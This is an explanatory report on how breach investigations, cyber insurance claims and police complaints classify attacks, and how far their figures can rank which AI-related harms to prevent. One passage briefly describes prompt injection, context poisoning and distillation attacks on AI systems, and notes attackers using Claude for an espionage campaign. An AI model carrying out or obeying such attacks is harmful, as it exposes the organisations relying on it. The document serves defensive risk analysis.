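# Using incident and insurance loss data to prioritize which AI harms to prevent

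## What counts as an incident, a loss and a cause

Incident and loss data record harm that has already happened, such as break-ins that investigators examined, losses that insurers paid for and frauds that victims reported to the police. Insurers use these records to set prices, and companies and governments consult them when deciding what to prevent. Ministries, AI developers and company security teams now face the same decision about AI, with limited budgets and a long list of possible harms, from a cloned voice that persuades a clerk to make a payment to a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. How far can records of past losses help them decide which harms to prevent first?

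The records come from several kinds of source. Breach investigations are the case files of specialists who work out what happened after a break-in. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the American telecoms company pools anonymised cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces and insurance brokers. Insurance claims show what policyholders lost and asked an insurer to pay. Two sellers of cyber insurance publish yearly analyses of their claims, Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) and Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026). Police complaints come from victims, in the United States through the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), whose yearly totals appear in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Surveys question a sample of organisations, including many that never reported anything. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation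 and Technology (DSIT) runs a large one, the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). AI incident databases collect cases in which an AI system played a part in harm or near-harm, and some recent laws require companies to report serious cases to a regulator.

### Incidents, breaches, claims and expected loss

An *incident* is an event that compromised or threatened a system, or in which an AI system was involved in harm or near-harm. A *breach* is an incident in which data are confirmed to have reached someone not entitled to them. Verizon requires this confirmation, so an incident in which an outsider could have read data, but may not have, is not a breach. An attack that floods a website with traffic until it stops responding is usually only an incident, however much business the owner loses, because it doesn't disclose data.

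A *claim* is a loss that a policyholder reports to an insurer, and it need not involve a break-in. In one case that Chubb describes, law firms sent a subscription website thousands of legal demands over the tracking code on its pages, and the matter settled for about $6.5 million. Claims data can also miss attacks. Daniel Woods, a researcher at Coalition, points out in Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk* that a customer who clicks on a bad link and contains the infection may never file a claim.

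Counts of any of these mean little without *exposure*, the amount of activity at risk. Two hundred claims from a thousand policies and two hundred from a million describe very different dangers. Exposure can be policy-years (one policy in force for one year) or, for AI, something like hours of use. *Frequency* is the number of incidents or claims per unit of exposure, *severity* is the average cost of one of them, and *expected loss* is frequency multiplied by severity. Woods gives a round figure for frequency: of 100,000 Coalition customers, about 1,500 suffer an incident in a year, or 1.5%. If the average incident cost $100,000 (an invented number, for the sake of the sum), then

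0.015 × $100,000 = $1,500 of expected loss per customer per year.

A threat that is one-tenth as likely but ten times as costly would have the same expected loss of $1,500. A budget holder might still worry more about the rarer threat, because a small firm can survive a $100,000 loss but not a $1 million one. Another reason is that in many loss records, a few very large events make up much of the total (a *heavy tail*).

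Insurers can do this calculation because they know how many policies they sold, and a survey team can because it knows how many organisations it questioned. Nobody knows how many organisations Verizon's contributors would have heard about if something had gone wrong, so Verizon gives most of its results as shares of all breaches. When one share goes up, the others must go down, even if the attacks behind them are as common as before.

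### Exploits, deception and stolen passwords

A *technical exploit* is an attack that uses a flaw in software or its configuration. Typically, the attacker targets a server running an old version of a program whose maker has already published a fix, or patch. *Social engineering* deceives a person into giving access, information or money. Its most common form is phishing, where the attacker sends a fraudulent message and waits for someone to act on it. In pretexting, the attacker invents a situation and uses it to manipulate the victim in a live exchange, for instance by calling the IT help desk and posing as an employee who has lost a phone and needs a new password. Verizon separates phishing from pretexting because staff need different training for each, since rules about suspicious emails don't prepare them for a convincing phone call.

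*Credential abuse*, which means logging in with stolen or guessed passwords, doesn't fit neatly into either exploits, which call for patches, or deception, which calls for training. The password may have come from a phishing page, from malware that copies data saved in a browser, or from guessing. VERIS, the shared vocabulary Verizon uses to code its cases, has seven categories of action (Malware, Hacking, Social, Misuse, Physical, Error and Environmental). A password guessed by brute force belongs under Hacking, while a phished one starts under Social, although the two can look identical in the login records.

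The totals also shift when the list of causes changes. For its 2026 edition, Verizon added pretexting to its list of ways attackers get in, and credential abuse accounted for 13% of breaches, excluding errors and insider misuse. Under the old list, it would have been 16%. The figure is lower because pretexting cases often include a stolen password, and Verizon could now classify them as pretexting instead.

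Fraud categories also overlap. The FBI defines business email compromise (BEC), in which criminals hijack or imitate business accounts to redirect payments, as a scam that works "through social engineering or computer intrusion techniques". It also puts SIM swapping on its chart of cyber threats, beside malware and ransomware, although its own definition describes social engineering, in which the criminal persuades a phone company to move the victim's number to another device. Insurers often use BEC only for a hijacked inbox and count the stolen payment separately, as *funds transfer fraud*, but Coalition traced 52% of its funds transfer fraud claims to a BEC. In 20% of such frauds, according to Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), the criminals sent the false instruction straight to the bank, without contacting the policyholder's employees. That counts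 as deceiving a person only if someone at the bank read the instruction.

### One attack, four labels

A hypothetical distributor of kitchen equipment has 80 staff. On Monday, a clerk follows an email to a copy of the company's login page and types in a password. The attacker uses it to enter the firm's remote-access system, which does not require a second proof of identity. The attacker then takes control of a file server through a flaw that the firm had not fixed, although a patch had been published two months earlier. The attacker copies the customer records and, on Friday night, runs ransomware, which blocks access to a system until someone pays. The firm refuses to pay and restores its files from backups. It spends $60,000 on outside technicians to investigate and rebuild the systems, and loses $140,000 in sales while they work.

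One could fairly name the email, the missing second login check or the unpatched server as the cause, since fixing any of the three might have stopped the attack or kept it small. Four recorders would record the week's events as follows.

| Recorder | Likely label | What the label hides |
|---|---|---|
| Breach investigator (Verizon) | Breach, entry by phishing | The unpatched server |
| Insurer (Chubb) | Ransomware claim | How the attacker got in |
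| Police complaint (FBI) | Ransomware, loss near $0 | The phishing, the copied data and the $200,000 |
| Survey (DSIT) | Phishing, ransomware and unauthorised access | The order of events |

Verizon's contributors may well record every step of a breach, but its ranking of *initial access vectors* (the first step by which an attacker got in) uses the first action that the analysts can determine. How a breach is classified therefore depends on which traces survive. For example, an attacker might phish a clerk, log in with the stolen password, exploit a flaw in a vendor's product on the server and leave a ransom note. If an investigator working backwards from the note finds the phishing email still in the clerk's mailbox, the case counts as phishing. If the email is gone, the earliest trace is the login, and the case counts as credential abuse. If the login records are gone too, the earliest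 trace is on the server, and the case counts as exploitation of a vulnerability. Verizon would then also count the breach among those with third-party involvement, because the flaw was in a vendor's product. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes intruders who stayed inside networks for nearly 400 days, while organisations commonly keep their logs for 90, so early traces can be lost.

An insurer starts from the loss. In one case that Chubb files under ransomware, the victim's security software largely prevented the encryption, but the attackers still stole health information and Social Security numbers of over 4 million people. Chubb reimbursed $4.7 million, of which $3.6 million went to notifying those people and monitoring their credit. Backups, the protection that the word "ransomware" suggests, would have saved very little of that money. Insurers often know the cause, but it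 is recorded in the forensic report and not in the claim category. Woods had to read such reports to learn how the attackers had got in.

Each IC3 complaint gets exactly one crime type. What happened to the distributor would fit at least three (phishing/spoofing, data breach and ransomware), and would most likely be recorded as ransomware. The FBI's loss figure for ransomware does not normally include lost business, time, wages, files, equipment or the cost of outside help to repair the damage. The distributor's $200,000 loss consists entirely of those items, and it paid no ransom, so its recorded loss could be zero. The FBI warns that its ransomware total is artificially low, partly because some victims give no figure at all.

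If the firm had been British and in DSIT's sample, an interviewer would have read out a list of attack types and asked for all that applied. The manager would have chosen phishing, ransomware and access by outsiders, and DSIT would have counted one attack under three types. When DSIT estimates the number of crimes, however, it follows the police rule that linked attacks count as one principal crime, and it counts phishing only if no other crime followed. It would leave out the phishing email and most likely count only the ransomware. DSIT can therefore label one attack in two different ways within a single survey. The cost would be the manager's own estimate, which DSIT now calls a "perceived" cost because many organisations do not track what an attack costs them.

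All four labels are defensible, but they don't all support the same decision. Someone choosing between a patching programme and staff training could find support for training in the investigator's file and for neither in the FBI's. Adding the tallies together would not give a reliable total, because the distributor may be in several of them. Another victim may be in none, because the harm did not make it through the *reporting funnel*, the series of filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a dataset.

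### Three kinds of AI harm

AI complicates the labels further, since it can be the attacker's tool, a product that goes wrong, or the thing under attack.

When an attacker or fraudster uses AI, the harm is *AI-enabled*. Chubb gives the example of a faked voice that imitates a finance chief and orders a transfer. Cyber loss data are directly relevant to this kind of harm, because a fraudulent payment is the same loss to the company whether a person or a machine imitated the voice. But the records mostly lack any sign that AI was involved. The FBI's "AI Related" tag is a descriptor that staff can add only after they have chosen a crime type. It means only that the complaint mentions AI, and victims who never suspected AI will not mention it.

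AI can also fail in ordinary use, with no attacker. A chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose, or a screening program turns down good applicants because of a bias that its makers missed. Cyber loss data help only by analogy here, because these failures may involve no stolen data or crime to report, and the person harmed is often not the policyholder. The data may suggest how such losses are spread or how much goes unreported, but they cannot be used to estimate how often chatbots misadvise patients. Insurers do see one borderline case, in which employees mistakenly upload personal information to a public chatbot. Chubb treats this as an AI-related incident, though the chatbot may have worked as intended.

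Finally, AI systems can themselves be attacked. In *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, a study for the insurers' body the Geneva Association, Pain and Romanosky (2026) name prompt injection and context poisoning as growing threats to companies that build AI into their operations. In prompt injection, the attacker slips instructions into text that the model will read, such as an incoming email. In context poisoning, the attacker corrupts material the model relies on. Google Cloud adds distillation attacks, in which an attacker queries a model on a large scale to train a copy on its answers. Prompt injection resembles phishing in that the attacker writes a persuasive message, but the reader is a program, so by the definitions above it is a technical exploit. If it ends in stolen records or money, existing cyber data can capture the loss, though perhaps not the cause. The nearest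 precedent for a copied model is the theft of trade secrets, though the comparison is loose.

Specialists sometimes disagree about what kind of harm an incident involved. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its AI model, Claude, to carry out most of an espionage campaign. Chubb calls Anthropic the victim of that campaign. Pain and Romanosky describe an attacker who used Anthropic's tool against multiple targets, which fits better because the attackers were after technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Chubb's description suggests preventing such harm by protecting the AI developer from intruders, while Pain and Romanosky's suggests monitoring what the developer's customers do with the model.

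## How attackers get in, according to breach investigations

Breach investigators' case files come closer than insurance claims or police complaints to recording how an attacker got in. Verizon has published such files for 19 years in its Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches at organisations in 145 countries.

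Attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of these breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Exploits overtook credential abuse as the most common way in. Phishing accounted for 16%, credential abuse 13% and pretexting 6%. Verizon also found what it calls a human element in 62% of breaches. A manager could accurately cite the 31% to argue for faster patching or the 62% to argue for more staff training.

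### Why exploits can lead while people appear in most breaches

The 31% is a share of the first steps in breaches, excluding errors and insider misuse. The 62% covers all breaches in which a person unintentionally contributed at any stage, as a share of all breaches.

The human element also covers much more than deception. The security company DomainTools reproduces Verizon's breakdown of the previous year's 60% figure. Credential abuse appeared in 32% of breaches, social engineering in 23%, errors in 14%, and malware that a user set off in 7%. These add up to 76%, so some breaches involved more than one. In the 2026 edition, social engineering of any kind appears in 21% of breaches. Better-trained staff would therefore have prevented fewer than 62% of breaches, probably far fewer, since thieves can steal a password without deceiving anyone.

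Credential abuse was the first step in 13% of breaches, but attackers used stolen or guessed passwords at some point in 39%. So in 26% of breaches, the attacker got in some other way and used a password later. Phishing and pretexting together began 22% of breaches. Even if all of those led to a stolen password, at least 4% of breaches began with something else, such as an exploit, before the attacker used a password. Verizon warns defenders not to delay multi-factor authentication because of the 13% figure.

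Suppose an attacker breaks into a company through an unpatched remote-access device, copies an administrator's password from it, logs in to the main servers and runs ransomware. That breach would count towards the 31% for exploits, the 39% for credential abuse at any stage and, going by the previous year's breakdown, the 62% for the human element, but not towards the 13%.

### What the attack patterns measure

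Verizon also sorts breaches into patterns, which give another different ranking: system intrusion at 61%, social engineering at 17%, basic web application attacks at 10%, miscellaneous errors at 8% and privilege misuse at 3%. A pattern describes the whole attack and groups cases with similar attackers, actions, targets and damage. Analysts use machine-learning models for much of the sorting.

System intrusion covers the more complex attacks, in which outsiders combine hacking with malware. Ransomware appears in 77% of them. Basic web application attacks are simpler and typically use a stolen password on a login page. Social engineering covers attacks that center on deceiving a person, whether to get a password, a payment or a way to install malware.

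A breach's pattern therefore doesn't show how the attacker got in. Stolen passwords and exploits each appear in 39% of system intrusion breaches. An attack that starts with a phishing email and ends in ransomware can also fall into this pattern, which Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) describes as mostly hacking and malware "with a dash of Social Engineering". Phishing and pretexting began roughly 4,400 breaches in the 2026 data, but the social engineering pattern contains only 3,814, so at least several hundred breaches that began with deception must be in other patterns. Reading the 17% as the share of breaches that begin with deception would underestimate that share, and reading the 61% as the share of "technical" attacks would count many breaches that began with phishing as technical.

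### How much of the fall in credential abuse is real

The share of breaches that began with credential abuse fell from 22% to 13% in a year. It would have been 16% under Verizon's old list of causes, so a third of the fall comes from the change to the list. Verizon added pretexting because several high-profile ransomware attacks had begun with it. It is less clear whether pretexting became more common, since Verizon describes its share as roughly unchanged in one chapter and substantially higher in another.

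This was the second relabelling in two years. In the first, for the 2025 edition, Verizon made the vectors mutually exclusive because it had been counting some complex breaches under both exploits and credential abuse. That cut the credential figure for the 2024 edition from 38% to 31%. The figures as first published show credential abuse falling 25 points, from 38% to 22% to 13%, but ten of those points come from the changes in method.

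The remaining fall is a fall in share, and the number of recorded cases went up. Applying the published shares to the published sample sizes gives approximate counts:

| First step | 2025 edition (about 9,900 breaches) | 2026 edition (about 19,900 breaches) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 2,000 (20%) | 6,200 (31%) |
| Credential abuse | 2,200 (22%) | 2,600 (13%) |

Recorded break-ins with stolen or guessed passwords rose by about a fifth, despite the narrower definition. Recorded exploits tripled, which lowered the share of everything else, so the 13% figure doesn't mean attackers are giving up on passwords. The whole collection also doubled in size, so neither count is a reliable measure of how attacks changed overall.

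### Why exploits rose

Verizon's main explanation is that organisations can't patch fast enough. Its evidence comes from scans of systems at more than 13,000 organisations. The scans looked for flaws on the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. In 2025, organisations completely fixed 26% of the listed flaws that the scans found, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

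Part of the problem is the growing number of flaws. The median organisation had 16 CISA-listed flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. In a larger set of records, the number of individual cases (one flaw on one machine) grew from 68.7 million in 2022 to 527.3 million in 2025, although the number of organisations barely changed. After 28 days, 35% of the 2025 cases were still open, compared with 27% in 2024. Verizon concludes that organisations did get worse at patching, but that the number of flaws was the deciding factor. Organisations fixed 63.7 million cases before CISA listed the flaws, up from 48.9 million the previous year.

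Organisations did not close more than about 40% of cases in the first week in any year. If that is close to a limit, the order in which they patch matters more than the effort they put in, and past attacks are a useful guide to that order. Verizon and a research partner followed about 1,000 flaws over six years and estimated, for each day, how likely attackers were to use a flaw again in the next 30 days, given how long ago they had last used it. The probability roughly halved once 30 days had passed without an attack, halved again by 90 days, and again by about nine months. After a year, it was about the same as for a flaw that nobody had ever exploited. Verizon advises that a flaw with recent attacks may deserve a patch before a listed one that attackers have not used recently. It adds that the pattern depends on attackers only being able to work on so many flaws at once, which AI tools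 may change.

Slow patching is still an incomplete explanation for the jump to 31%. The organisations with scanners are not the same group as those that suffered the breaches, so the data don't link slow patching to individual breaches, and Verizon says its methods can find correlation but not cause. Faster patching also can't prevent attacks that happen before a patch exists. Google Cloud estimates that in 2025 attackers first exploited a flaw, on average, seven days before its maker released a fix. The three flaws that turned up most often in its investigations were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, and attackers probably used all three before a patch existed.

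Even so, patches would have stopped some of those attackers. Google Cloud tracked at least four groups that probably exploited the SAP flaw before the patch in April 2025, and six more that did so afterwards. For the Microsoft flaw, at least two groups did so before the patch and three after it. Verizon found that 80% of the listed flaws that attackers used almost every day dated from before 2024, so organisations had had a long time to fix them.

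### A second set of case files

*M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) draws on the work of Mandiant, Google Cloud's incident response business, which companies hire to investigate and clean up after an attack. It reports that exploits were the first step in 32% of intrusions in 2025, almost exactly Verizon's figure, but its figures for deception differ from Verizon's. Voice phishing, in which the attacker talks to the victim by phone, came second at 11%, and email phishing began only 6% of intrusions, down from 14% in 2024.

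| Way in | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Phishing | 16% | 6% (email only) | 15% (email only) |
| Live deception | 6% (pretexting) | 11% (voice) | 23% (voice) |
| Stolen passwords | 13% | 9% | 16% |
| Compromise of a supplier | Separate measure | 5% | 17% |
| Insiders | Left out | 6% | 14% |

The cloud column covers intrusions that targeted data or software in a cloud service. Google Cloud found that exploits began only 6% of these and voice phishing 23%. This makes sense because the provider usually maintains the software and the customer decides who may log in, so an attacker who wants a customer's data is better off obtaining a login than looking for a flaw. For a company that keeps most of its data in such services, the overall ranking would put the wrong threat first.

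A few criminal groups can also shift these figures considerably. The trade publication SecurityWeek attributes the voice phishing in cloud cases largely to two groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider. In one campaign that Google Cloud describes, callers persuaded employees to hand over credentials and approve a malicious copy of a legitimate business application, giving it access to the company's data. In another, they rang IT help desks, posed as employees and asked for new passwords. If the police arrested one of these groups, the share of voice phishing could fall sharply without any company improving its defences.

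Phishing's share stayed at 16% in Verizon's data, while email phishing's share in Mandiant's data has fallen every year since 2022, when it was 22%. Definitions probably explain some of the gap, because Verizon also counts text messages as phishing and Mandiant refined its deception categories in its latest edition. Both describe live deception as a growing concern. Verizon compared simulated attacks that companies run on their own staff and found a median success rate of about 2% for phone calls and text messages, 40% higher than the 1.4% for email. The phone and text figure is based on only 35 campaigns, compared with 8,395 for email.

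Mandiant also has a category called prior compromise, in which the attacker gets access from another intruder. It began 10% of all intrusions and 30% of those involving ransomware, where it was the most common vector. Typically, one group infects many computers through malicious advertisements or hacked websites and passes the access on to a ransomware gang. According to Google Cloud, the median time between the first infection and this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A defender who learns that a ransomware attack began with prior compromise still doesn't know how the first intruder got in.

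Most of the malicious insiders in Google Cloud's data were North Korean IT workers who got hired under false or stolen identities. Because the workers deceived recruiters, these cases also count as social engineering under the definitions used here.

### Who ends up in each sample

Neither collection is a random sample of attacks. Verizon combines its own paid investigations with its partners' records. A case normally needs at least one known type of action and at least seven filled-in details to qualify, although confirmed breaches can qualify with fewer details. Verizon leaves out attacks on private individuals unless an organisation was also a victim. It acknowledges that publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to reach it than classified ones. Its margin of error of 0.9 percentage points covers only random variation in sampling, not bias in who contributes.

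Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to Verizon's report, explains that an attack appears in the data only if it succeeded, somebody noticed it, the record was good enough and a contributor had it. Attacks that good defences stopped are therefore missing. Ransomware was present in 48% of the breaches that met all these conditions, which does not mean that a company has a 48% chance of a ransomware attack.

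Mandiant's sample consists of its clients, which are organisations that noticed an attack or heard about it from someone else, and could pay specialists to deal with it. SecurityWeek cautioned about an earlier edition of the firm's report that its statistics describe those clients and not attacks worldwide, and this still applies. Mandiant measures its work in hours, over 500,000 in 2025, rather than in incidents. It told SecurityWeek that one investigation can turn up several intruders, and that it is hard to say whether that is one incident or four.

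The two samples contain very different attacks. Ransomware appears in 48% of Verizon's breaches but only 13% of Mandiant's investigations. Google Cloud saw no attempt to make money in 70% of its investigations, and spies were a growing share of the groups it encountered. Exploits began up to 70% of espionage breaches in Verizon's 2025 data. Verizon's 31% and Mandiant's 32% for exploits are therefore averages over different mixes of attacks, and their close match is partly luck. The match still suggests that exploits are a leading way into many kinds of organisations, but it doesn't establish their exact share.

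#### Cases with an unknown start

Investigators often cannot determine how an attacker got in, and Google Cloud calculates its shares only from investigations that identified a vector. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) reports that in the previous year, 2024, investigators could not determine the vector in 34% of intrusions. Exploits made up 33% of the rest. Their true share of all intrusions that year was therefore between about 22%, if none of the unknown cases were exploits, and 56%, if all of them were.

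The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but there is little reason to expect the unknown cases to resemble the known ones. A login with a valid password looks like ordinary work. Network devices, which attackers often exploit, have little storage and can't run standard security software, so they keep few traces of an attack. Both kinds of attack are probably more common among the unknown cases than phishing is, because phishing emails tend to stay in a mailbox.

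Verizon treats "unknown" as "unmeasured" and leaves a breach out of the sample for any question whose answer is unknown. Even so, the four vectors with published shares add up to only 66%. The sample for those shares is almost as large as the number of breaches that remain after excluding errors and misuse, which suggests that the other third still includes many poorly documented cases. If so, exploits would account for more than 31% of breaches with a well-documented start, and the shares of phishing and credential abuse would also be higher than the published figures.

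#### Changing contributors

Year-to-year comparisons are weaker than comparisons within a year, because Verizon's contributors come and go. For the previous edition, Verizon used only a sample of the ransomware data available to it, so that ransomware wouldn't dominate the dataset. For the 2026 edition, it added partners and collected more data in bulk from the activity of ransomware groups and from public extortion and espionage campaigns. Such campaigns often use one software flaw against many victims, as in the mass theft of documents through the Oracle flaw in 2025. Collecting more of them would raise the share of breaches that begin with an exploit even if attackers behaved the same way.

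New contributors can change the figures for past years. After several firms that handle ransom payments began contributing data, Verizon had to revise the median payments it had already published for 2023 and 2024. The downward trend remained, which is somewhat reassuring. Verizon is also cautious about the rise in basic web application attacks, which might mean that attacks increased or only that its partners now see more of them.

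Mandiant's data are a rough check on the trend and do not confirm it. Attackers got in through exploits in 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2022, 38% in 2023, 33% in 2024 and 32% in 2025. Verizon's share rose by more than half in a year, while Mandiant's stayed flat. Attackers may have long used exploits against the kind of organisation that hires Mandiant and only recently begun using them against others. Much of Verizon's rise may also come from how it collected its cases. The evidence for the current level is much better than the evidence that it has risen.

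Averages across industries can also mislead. In Verizon's data, 38% of breaches in manufacturing began with exploits and 13% with phishing. In finance and insurance, the figures were 22% and 20%, close enough that a bank would have little reason to rank one above the other.

### What a count of break-ins leaves out

Both sources count break-ins, but fraud often doesn't need one. If a criminal sends a clerk a false invoice from a lookalike address and the clerk pays it, money is lost but no data reach an outsider, so there is no breach. The same is true of frauds against individuals. Verizon's phishing share has stayed flat although attackers now use AI to write their messages. Verizon noted that attackers might be having more success against private individuals, which its data could not show. Mandiant sees some payment fraud, but only in cases that clients ask it to investigate.

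These percentages also don't reflect cost, because every breach counts equally. In April 2025, a ransomware attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer disrupted online sales, stock tracking and refrigerator monitoring for weeks, with estimated losses of £300 million. In a ranking of how attackers get in, it counts the same as a break-in at a small firm that lost a few customer records.

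## What attacks cost, according to insurance claims

Insurance claims record the part of an attack's cost that insurers covered, which counts of break-ins leave out. Dividing a year's claims for each kind of attack by the number of policies gives the average insured cost per policyholder.

### Expected loss per policy

Coalition's 2025 figures cover more than 100,000 policyholders in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. The claims frequency was 1.54%, and the average claim cost $116,000. Business email compromise (hijacked inboxes) was the most common kind of claim, at 0.47% of policies, according to Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026). Funds transfer fraud (payments sent to criminals) followed at 0.42%, and ransomware made up 21% of claims. The rest were other losses to policyholders (17%) and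 third-party claims (4%), according to Business Insurance's *Business email compromise tops cyber claims* (2026).

| Claim type | Frequency | Average cost | Expected loss per policy | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked inbox (BEC) | 0.47% | $27,000 | $127 | 7% |
| Funds transfer fraud (FTF) | 0.42% | $141,000 | $592 | 33% |
| Ransomware | 0.32% | $269,000 | $870 | 49% |
| Everything else | 0.32% | about $61,000 | $197 | 11% |
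| All claims | 1.54% | $116,000 | $1,786 | 100% |

The row for everything else is the total minus the three named kinds. Coalition (2026) gave the average ransomware claim as $269,000 when it announced its report, while the trade press gives $262,000. Using the lower figure would reduce ransomware's expected loss by about $23.

Ranking attacks by cost reverses their ranking by frequency. A hijacked inbox is about one and a half times as common as ransomware but costs a tenth as much. But the $127 per policy understates what a company would gain by securing its mailboxes, because it leaves out the 52% of transfer frauds that began with a hijacked inbox, at an average loss of $112,000. Those frauds add about $245 per policy, so hijacked inboxes contribute to roughly a fifth of the total expected loss.

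Ransom payments are a small part of what ransomware costs. In 2025, 14% of Coalition's ransomware victims paid, at an average of $355,000, or about $50,000 per ransomware claim. Risk & Insurance's *Ransom Payments Drop 44% Even as Cyber Claims Surge, Cowbell Reports* (2026) reports that the average ransom payment at another insurer, Cowbell, fell by about 44% over several years. Most of the money goes to recovery, lost business and the consequences of stolen data. Attacks that only encrypted files cost Coalition's policyholders $138,000 on average, compared with $299,000 for attacks that also involved data theft.

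### How much of the cost begins with deception

Coalition attributes 71% of its transfer frauds to social engineering. If no ransomware attack began with deception, that 71% ($420 per policy) and all hijacked inboxes ($127) add up to $547, or 31% of the total. If every ransomware attack did, social engineering would account for $1,417, or 79%.

The lower figure, 31%, is approximate. Frauds that deceived an employee cost less than the average fraud, $127,000 according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026), and adjusting for this would lower the 31% to 28%. The figure could be lower still because an attacker can take over an inbox with a password stolen by malware, without deceiving anyone. False instructions sent straight to banks would add about ten points if bank employees read and believed them. These adjustments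 are small compared with the 48-point gap that depends on ransomware.

In Coalition's data, 38% of ransomware incidents began with software exploits and 27% with compromised credentials. Exploits don't deceive anyone, so at most 62% of the incidents began with deception. If incidents cost about the same however they began, social engineering accounts for at most about 61% of the total cost, down from the earlier maximum of 79%. Narrowing the range further would require knowing how attackers got the credentials and how the remaining 35% of incidents began.

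Other insurers report conflicting findings on how ransomware attacks begin. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 100,000 policy-years of claims, found that 87% of ransomware claims began through a remote access service, which lets employees reach the company's network or computers from outside, typically through a virtual private network (VPN). None of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025 began with an email. Chubb found that phishing was the most common way in. It accounted for 41.4% of Chubb's ransomware incidents in 2025, while severe software vulnerabilities accounted for 9.5%, according to Risk & Insurance's *US Cyber Breach Costs Hit Record $10.2 Million*.

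At-Bay also publishes the average cost of claims by how the attacker got in, across all kinds of attack. Email was the way in for 52% of claims, which averaged $109,000, and remote access for 24%, which averaged $433,000. Multiplying each share of claims by its average cost puts email at about 29% of the total cost and remote access at about 53%. Email's 29% is close to the 31% from Coalition's figures because both include the fraud that arrives by email and leave out nearly all ransomware.

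### Where the 85.3% figure comes from

Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) gives a much larger figure for social engineering, 85.3%. Resilience insures larger companies, with average yearly revenue of about $2 billion. The 85.3% is social engineering's share of incurred losses (what an insurer has paid on claims plus what it has set aside for them) in the first half of 2026. Social engineering accounted for 21.7% of the number of claims.

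A share of losses is easy to confuse with a share of claims. *Move Fast Get Phished* (Hinton, 2026) correctly describes the 85.3% as a share of losses, but the summary on its web page calls it a share of "insured cyber claims". A reader who took that literally would think fraudulent messages and calls cause six in seven claims, when they cause about one in five.

Most of the 85.3% of losses that Resilience attributes to social engineering came from extortion, which is mainly ransomware and threats to publish stolen data. Extortion caused 73% of Resilience's losses but made up only 5.8% of its claims. Causes other than social engineering account for 14.7% of losses. Even if all of those losses were extortion, the other 58 of extortion's 73 percentage points would be attributed to social engineering, so it accounts for at least about 80% of extortion losses. In one case, attackers flooded an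 employee at an architecture firm with email, then called on Microsoft Teams, posing as the security team and offering to help. The employee installed a remote-access tool, and within hours the attackers controlled an administrator's account. They demanded $2 million, which the firm did not pay.

Resilience points out that the share was only 17.7% two years earlier and calls the increase the largest movement in its portfolio. But the total that these shares divide shrank greatly over those two years. Resilience publishes the number of claims per 100 policies, the proportion of claims with a loss, and the average loss on those claims. Multiplying the three gives the loss per policy. For the first half of 2026, that is 0.459 claims per policy × 3.4% × $470,000, or about $7,300.

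| Half-year | Social engineering's share of losses | All losses per policy | Social engineering losses per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 17.7% | $26,400 | $4,700 |
| Second half of 2024 | 41.3% | $25,200 | $10,400 |
| First half of 2025 | 46.9% | $19,300 | $9,000 |
| Second half of 2025 | 75.2% | $12,200 | $9,200 |
| First half of 2026 | 85.3% | $7,300 | $6,300 |

Social engineering's share of losses nearly quintupled between the first half of 2024 and 2026, while its loss per policy rose by about a third and ended lower than in any of the previous three half-years. The first half of 2024 was unusual because attacks on suppliers shared by many clients caused 81.5% of losses. Without supplier losses, social engineering would have made up 96% of the total in that period, against 87% in 2026. Resilience warns that the latest figures will grow as open claims mature, so the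 apparent fall since 2025 may not last.

The same problem affects transfer fraud, whose share of Resilience's losses rose from 2.9% to 9.2% in two years because other losses fell. Resilience's own totals imply that the average transfer fraud claim was about $32,000 in early 2024 and $31,000 in early 2026. Transfer fraud's share of claims climbed from 4.8% to 11.3% in the first half of 2025 and then fell back to 4.7%, and Resilience instead concluded from these shares that each fraud was becoming much more expensive. Judson Dressler, who heads the company's Risk Operations Center, told CFO Dive (2026) that criminals had moved to "big game hunting", with fewer but larger thefts.

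### Why insurers disagree about how ransomware gets in

Much of the disagreement is probably due to some insurers tracing attacks further back than others. Suppose an employee installs a fake browser update containing an infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords. A criminal gang buys the VPN password, logs in and runs ransomware. At-Bay would presumably record the cause as remote access, and Coalition would presumably record it as compromised credentials. Resilience might well record it as social engineering, because it assigns each loss to whatever failed first and its reviewers look for earlier infections. It found signs of infostealers in many recent extortion cases and often traced them to a fake update or a page that collects passwords.

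Resilience does not give a count of those cases, but it cites Verizon's finding that 73% of ransomware victims had an infostealer infection or a password leak in the year before the attack. That makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove that the attackers used those passwords, since a large company may have some leaked password in most years.

Insurers also have different customers. More than 40% of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025 came from one criminal group, Akira, which concentrated on companies with devices made by the security firm SonicWall. An insurer with many such customers would see a surge in attacks through remote access, even if attackers elsewhere used phishing. At-Bay identified a SonicWall device in 55% of the ransomware incidents that came through remote access, which would be 48% of all ransomware claims. It also says that one claim in three started with a SonicWall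 device. Both figures could be right if At-Bay knew how the attackers got in for only about 70% of claims.

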